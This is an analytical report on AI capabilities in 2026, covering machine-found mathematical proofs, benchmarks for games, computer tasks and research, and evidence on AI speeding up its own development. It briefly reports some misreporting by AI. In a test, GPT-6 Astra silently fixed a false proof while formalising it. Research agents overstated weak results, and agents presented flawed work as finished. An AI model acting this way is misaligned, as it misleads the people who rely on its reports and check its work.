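According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that they took 88 hours, plus another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. If every agent had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but the figure gives some idea of how much computing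 power can now go into a single question.

OpenAI's result covers two of the four versions of the problem, those in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, would accept a solution to any of the four. Whether a singularity can form without an outside force is a separate question. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a claimed proof that it can, but nobody has confirmed it yet.

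Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and found that they don't match. For example, one step of the written proof states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

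Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model silently corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, but the submitted argument was still wrong.

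Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows that OpenAI's theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They want mathematicians to review the written proof as they would any other. They also prove that no computer program could faithfully translate every mathematical text. Specialists can still compare the written and Lean versions of a particular proof, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

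Review of the written argument may still take the several years that Todd thought possible, but the theorem itself is on much firmer ground.

#### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so they are best treated as claims until somebody checks them. Even with a Lean proof, readers still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about, as they did with Erdős problem 124.

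The number of manuscripts also can't show how often the model succeeds, because it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. In Epoch AI's test of 68 open Erdős problems, AI solved two, or about 3%, on a fixed budget. It might have solved more with a larger budget, and some of the 68 may be extremely hard. But the result suggests that AI can't yet solve every problem mathematicians give it.

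#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary written proof.

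The next day the developers and users of Lean certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- **The statement.** Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
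- **The logic.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

These checks rule out the problem with Aristotle's Erdős proof, where the system proved an easier statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also verified a more general result, which extends the hypothesis to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

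Mathematicians don't yet fully understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. A team at Anthropic cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines within days, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written guides to it. But according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete readable account as of December 2026. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

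The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, at least two more years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Because of these rules, the fact that its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November is weak evidence against the proof.

Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The proof is therefore evidence of what a strong mathematician and a model can do together. It also solved a famous problem decades before most surveyed researchers expected. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller new result about the same function, and recommended that a human number theorist validate that result.

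Reasoning no longer lags on problems with checkable answers, and in one comparison it is ahead of realism. AI has found, or helped to find, proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations, while the spoken-dialogue systems that researchers tested in 2025 couldn't pass for human in a one-minute chat. The best mathematical results did need expert direction or enormous computing power, so an ordinary chatbot may still get a difficult proof wrong.

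### Questions without an answer key

A program can't check the answers to most questions people face at work, such as whether to close a shop or perform an operation. Reddy (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calls the lack of a reliable way to check such answers the verification gap, and argues that recent progress in reasoning has been concentrated where checking is easy and reliable.

Developers can use a human or another AI model as the marker instead, but such a judge makes mistakes. Reddy calculates what these cost when a model writes *N* answers and the judge picks the one it rates highest. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *N* answers is roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average. A judge whose ratings have a correlation of *ρ* with true quality gains only *ρ* times as much. To do as well as a perfect judge with *N* answers, it therefore needs

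*M* = *N*^(1/*ρ*²)

answers. Suppose a perfect judge chooses from ten. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 would need about 110 answers to do equally well, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would need 10,000. More computing power can make up for a poor judge, but it quickly becomes very expensive.

The formula is only a rough guide. Reddy reports that a replication falsified two of his quantitative claims, and real answers needn't follow a bell curve. The problem may be worse in practice, because a judge that chooses from thousands of answers is more likely to encounter one with a flaw it can't detect.

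Direct evidence that reasoning works less well on such questions comes from *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), which tested two leading commercial models on four tasks that call for subjective judgement. One was a general-purpose model and the other a reasoning model. The scores are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Task | General model, answering directly | General model, told to reason first | Reasoning model |
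|---|---|---|---|
| Task I | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| Task II | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.564 |

The third task showed the same pattern. On the fourth, reasoning helped the general model but not the reasoning model. Taking the most common of eight answers didn't remove reasoning's disadvantage. On Task II, with this method, the model scored 0.690 when it answered directly and 0.574 when it reasoned first.

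Telling the general model to reason lowers its score only slightly on both tasks in the table, and the reasoning model may differ from the general one in ways other than reasoning. Only the result with eight answers shows a large loss within one model. A lower score is also hard to interpret on a subjective question, because the answer counted as correct is itself somebody's judgement. The study is good evidence that reasoning doesn't bring the same gains here as in mathematics, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

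Reasoning probably still lags on questions whose answers nobody can check. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding is further evidence of this, but the lag is much less certain than the progress in mathematics. When nobody can check the answers, it is hard to train models to reason better and hard to measure any lag.

The boundary between the two kinds of question can move. A few years ago, research-level proofs needed human referees, but Lean can now check many of them. Reddy proposes something similar for claims about the world, by having a model attach probabilities to its reasoning steps and scoring them against what happens. His method uses proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to someone who reports their true belief. One such rule sets the penalty at (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *r* is 1 if the event happens and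 0 if it doesn't. If a model's true estimate is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

This could work for questions whose answers come quickly and often, such as next week's sales. It would be much harder for the manager's decision about the shop. If she closes it, she can learn whether the forecast for closing was right, but nobody can ever check the forecast for keeping it open.

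## Which human capabilities AI still lacks

The manager deciding whether to close her shop draws on more than reasoning. She remembers how last winter went, keeps track of a dozen unfinished jobs, and sees that the stockroom is half empty. Researchers have tests for some of these abilities. AI's scores for a few of them have risen from almost nothing to high within months, but hardly any scores exist for others.

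### A profile from October 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten mental abilities and scored two OpenAI models on them, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Each ability is worth ten points, and full marks represent a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
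| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date because GPT-5 is more than a year old. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so later models can't score higher, even though they have proved theorems that no human had proved.

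The profile is still a useful guide to where the gaps were. Nearly two-thirds of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store new memories, and vision was weak. The ten abilities don't include physical skill, completing a long task or judging the quality of research, though other tests cover some of these.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that test whether a system can learn how something works by trying it. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People with no preparation solved all 135, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

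The score depends on how many actions the player uses as well as on finishing. For each level it is

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the AI used. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. Beating the baseline earns no bonus, because the score for a level can't exceed 100%.

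People solved every game, but an ordinary person would not score 100%. The Decoder describes the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, which most people would not match. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, instead describes it as the median among players who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, about what someone would get by finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline.

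When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these models used the same basic harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

ARC Prize then ran Astra with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, and Astra's score rose to 99.9%. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and its private reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features to keep that reasoning. When the record of the game grows too long, this harness condenses it instead of cutting off the oldest part, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

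| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. So Astra could figure out how these games worked, but in the Standard harness it kept losing what it had figured out.

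OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it began to lose the early moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

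Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with other models, because they all used the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. But 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer can get, because the adapter behind that score relies on ordinary options that any developer using OpenAI's models can switch on.

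François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings open to all users, but not software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An earlier experiment supports this rule. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-written harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

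The lower score does show that Astra was not good enough at choosing what to write down. A person who forgot everything except her notes after each move would probably also do worse.

Developers have known the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games since March, so it is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games still are to new models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later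 than Opus 5.

Even so, Astra's use of experience is impressive. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, because AI usually needs far more practice than people do. Astra is still much more expensive than a person. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, which would be about $140 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

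ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, these games each have a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Remembering after the session ends

The adapter helped Astra remember what it had learned during one game. An employee has to remember things for years, but current models have no natural way to do that because their parameters stay fixed after training.

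A developer could keep training a model on each day's work, but the same parameters support everything the model can do, so adjusting them to fit a new lesson can damage old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old examples helps, but it is a clumsy way to absorb one correction from one customer. Many customers share the same model, so the developer would have to keep a separate version for each or risk passing one firm's secrets to another. Each altered version could also behave in ways that nobody had tested.

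Developers therefore keep new information outside the parameters. The simplest way is to give the model a long record of earlier work to reread each time. If the record is too long, software can condense it, or store it in files and search them for whatever seems relevant. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes such long inputs and searches as ways to "fake persistence".

That criticism is fair if the aim is to reproduce human memory, but an employer mainly wants last month's correction applied this month. A file of notes may be enough for that. For example, one line is enough to record how a customer wants dates written.

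Notes work less well when nobody knows in advance what will matter. A summary may leave out the detail that turns out to be important, and a search may miss a relevant note that uses different words. Practical skill is also hard to put into writing. An experienced editor can improve a paragraph without being able to list the rules she follows, so a model can't learn her skill just by reading her notes.

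Programs can store some skills that ordinary notes can't. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It also compared its predictions with what happened. The model can reuse programs like these without any change to its parameters.

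The 2026 results show that better memory software can greatly improve learning within a single game. They don't show that a model can build expertise over months in a changing workplace, where it would have to apply lessons from one project to another and discard those that no longer held. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is more relevant to that problem, because it concerns information from earlier sessions. Scoring a current model on the same test, with and without its notes, would show how much of the gap the notes have closed.

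### Finishing a long computer task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI can complete the kind of work people do at a computer, using software that ranges from email and banking to design. In one of its 108 tasks, the AI must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and checking the order against an email inbox and a bank account. While it works, a new email changes the task. The AI must also notice an inconsistency in the documents and ask the user about it.

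The median task in the new version of the OSWorld benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the earlier version. Two people independently completed each new task before it was added, to confirm it was possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked edition of the earlier version but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks in the new one, which was the best result in June 2026.

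The benchmark also gives partial credit. Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, such as entering the correct amount in the right box, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on this measure. If every task counts equally, the tasks it completed account for 20.6 points of that score, and it earned about 43% of the available credit on the rest. A partly correct expense claim may still be of little use to an employee who has to find and correct the mistakes.

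The agents' main difficulties were forgetting conditions in the instructions, missing messages that arrived during the task, and guessing when they should have asked, rather than clicking the right buttons or writing code. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. They did worst on the longest tasks, where the rate of full completion fell towards zero even when partial scores stayed high.

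Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit, so the comparable June figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. The rise is about 18 points in three months, although OpenAI was testing its own models and its set-up may have differed.

Astra must have finished less than 72.6% of the tasks, unless it earned no credit on the rest. If it earned 43% of the credit on unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, it completed about half of them all. If it earned 60%, it completed just under a third. Either would be a large improvement on 20.6%, but somebody would still have to check a great deal of work.

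The choice of tools can affect these scores too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that most of the main results for OSWorld 2.0 come from agents that use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, whereas its own agent can also type commands to inspect files and run scripts. The same language model controls that agent, answers its questions in the role of the user, and marks whatever a program can't. The model's marking makes up about 12% of the total score on average, so it can't distort the result much.

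A newer test, Agents' Last Exam, covers a wider range of work. It has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Its leaderboard uses a smaller set of 122. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is steady progress for two and a half months, though this test also gives partial credit.

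OpenAI's results on another test give a better idea of reliability. The questions ask for figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. It got at least one attempt wrong on the other 37.5%, and an employer who asks only once can't tell whether the answer they got is a wrong one.

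*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure how much remote work AI can automate. Its scores are from October 2025, before any of the models that now lead on OSWorld 2.0, so they don't show what AI can do today.

### Judging open-ended research

A program can check whether an expense claim contains the right amount, but it can't judge whether a study has answered an interesting question or whether the researcher should have abandoned the first idea and started again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on these judgments by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then marked the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

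This arrangement kept the agents from finding the answers online and meant that the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for running experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1. The highest mark in any category was 3 out of 4, for originality, and the authors complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

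The agents began well, with ideas much like those of the original authors. Then they tested the ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, decided the ideas were wrong, and presented these weak results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

The agents also made poor use of good advice. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to what they had already written.

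The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers also rejected the drafts, so bias probably doesn't explain the result. A lack of time probably doesn't either. The agents had six days, much less than the months the authors had taken, but both stopped with hours left and more than half their model budget unspent. The more serious limitation is that there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

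Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. A conference workshop accepted one by Sakana's AI Scientist in 2025, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted another by a system called Zochi, with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such successes because acceptance depends partly on luck. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a new committee would reject about half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that get in. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

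Models have improved since this experiment, but METR's November assessment supports the same conclusion. Its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Neither result contradicts the advances in mathematics, because a model working on a theorem can use a proof checker to find out that an attempt has failed, whereas Kirgis's agents had to recognise for themselves that their research was not good enough.

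### Seeing and handling things

Success at ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that a model can see well, because models receive each frame of the game as text. Hendrycks and colleagues tested vision directly, and GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10, up from 0 for GPT-4. Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that the models they tested also had trouble judging whether objects in videos moved correctly.

AI also struggles to locate items precisely on a screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives the example of AppAgent, a 2024 system that operated smartphones. Even when it identified the right item, its action could fail because it got the item's position slightly wrong. People rarely have this trouble with a button they can see. *OSWorld 2.0* still lists precise visual and spatial work as one reason its tasks are hard.

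In a sign of improvement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The game waits for the player's input, so a model can take any amount of time to examine each image. The result shows that a model can see well enough to play a slow game, but it doesn't include a score to compare with GPT-5's.

A robot has to see and act at the same time, and it can't undo a mistake by restoring a file. In the latest result, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

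This is real work rather than a demonstration, but a 96% success rate means 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the line can recover from a dropped or misplaced part and how often human workers make the same mistake. Factories are also among the easier places for robots, because engineers can control the lighting and the parts' position and order of arrival.

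In an unfamiliar home, the robot would have to find the cutlery drawer, notice that it sticks, and avoid the dog. Sorting parts well is weak evidence that it could do this. LeCun's complaint that no robot can do what an untrained 10-year-old can do concerns this kind of flexibility, so the factory result doesn't refute it.

### Which gaps are closing

| Ability and test | People | Earlier AI score | Latest AI score |
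|---|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 48% for the average tester on the public games (OpenAI's estimate) | 0.37%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| Long computer tasks: OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Two people completed each task | 54.8%, June 2026 | 72.6%, September 2026 (OpenAI's figure) |
| Visual processing: Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 out of 10, by definition | 0, GPT-4 | 4, GPT-5 |
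| Storing new memories: Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 out of 10, by definition | 0, GPT-4 | 0, GPT-5 |
| Open-ended research: Kirgis and colleagues | No score for the original papers | None | 1 and 2 out of 6, 2026 |
| Sorting parts in a factory | No comparable figure | None | 96%, November 2026 |

AI is catching up with humans fastest at learning unfamiliar games, and with good memory software it has nearly closed the gap on this test. It is also improving quickly at long computer tasks, although the partial scores make it look closer to replacing an office worker than it is. AI vision had improved by 2025, but the scores here are too old to show how much it has improved since.

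There is much less measured progress in lasting memory, research judgement and robots' ability to cope with unfamiliar places. Scores for memory storage stayed at zero between two generations of models, which shows a lack of progress, but the second generation dates from 2025. Research judgement was tested in one small experiment, with no earlier score for comparison, so nobody can say how fast it is improving. The factory result doesn't measure how well robots cope with unfamiliar places.

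As with reasoning, AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a program can grade the result. A research attempt like those in Kirgis's experiment takes most of a week, and an expert needs days to judge it. GPT-6.2 Astra may already be a better researcher than the agents Kirgis tested, but its benchmark scores don't show whether it is. To find out, someone would have to give it another unpublished question and ask the authors to grade the result.

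## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI's skill at research matters more to a forecast than its skill at most other jobs, because AI could use that skill to build better AI. The next model would then be a better researcher, and progress could get faster with each generation.

Even a small effect of this kind moves forecasts by years. At a steady four months per doubling, METR's trend reaches year-long tasks at 80% success 37 months after May 2026. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be 25 months, and if each took 10% longer, it would be 57 months. Two forecasters who agreed about what AI can do today could therefore expect the milestone at very different times, one in mid-2028 and the other in early 2031.

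The usual name for AI improving AI is recursive self-improvement, or RSI. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback, while others reserve it for full autonomy or for faster-than-exponential growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the narrower question of whether AI has started a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution would be enough to keep progress speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

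### A simple model of the loop

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company can get from a fixed set of chips. It rises when researchers find better ways to train and run models. If AI does all of this research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it. The time needed is therefore multiplied by

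2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work and 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
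| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| All four | 15 months | 24 months | 90 months |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. When *r* is 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than 21 months. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to slow progress.

Values close to 1 are harder to recognise. At 1.1, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last, so progress becomes twice as fast only after 11 doublings. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. A company could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the loop is still below the threshold.

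### The limits set by chips and experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If an idea takes a week to plan and program and another week to train and test, an AI that did the first part instantly would only double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Chips can't run experiments while they are running an AI that does research.

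Better software partly relieves this shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments. But it may not help enough if larger models need larger experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues say nobody has established whether they do.

AI may also improve only some parts of the software. Suppose a company uses half its training compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut total compute by 45%, but even reducing its compute to zero would cut the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

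Higher revenue can pay for more chips, which loosens these limits. But this part of the loop is slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than installing better software.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much research AI can do alone. Between March and October, AI agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

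The results depended heavily on the kind of work. The figures below for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
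| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

A curve like METR's gives a rough estimate of how these changes affect the time horizon. If the two groups of tasks average three and six hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 55 minutes in March to about 140 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are crude because they use only two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, 17 minutes is close to the 16 that Naam calculated for OpenAI. The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

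Some of the rise in the agents' success rate may not come from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers learned to keep back the tasks it was likely to fail, and it would understate the progress if they began handing over harder ones.

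OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. When the company asked staff how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. Asked separately about their team's people, they gave a median answer of 40%. But heavy use doesn't prove that the agents speed up research. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

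People also still came up with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

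The most relevant figure is how fast OpenAI's models are improving. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's figure for the whole field is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, though some of the difference may come from the two versions of the index. So far, the agents have improved rapidly, while the pace of model improvement at OpenAI has increased only modestly.

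### What the High rating means

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has both rated High for self-improvement and released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls below the threshold for High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the High threshold if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to make nearly this comparison, and 27 preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

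The High rating is therefore about assistance. It doesn't mean that the model can run research by itself or that the loop already sustains itself. The framework's next level, Critical, is much closer to that, since it requires a superhuman AI research scientist, or several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

Infobae also reports that OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which monitors its models and can stop them, before letting more of its staff use GPT-6.2 Astra.

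### Anthropic's figures and METR's visit

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of it Claude led. The figure also doesn't show how much Claude contributes to progress on the next model, because people could be leading all the important projects.

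At first Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its estimates then rose quickly, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and later about 1.7 times in a document for the Haiku model. METR's November figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Based on the public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

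METR's study is the best outside evidence so far, because its staff saw internal data and interviewed researchers. But readers can't check most of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up.

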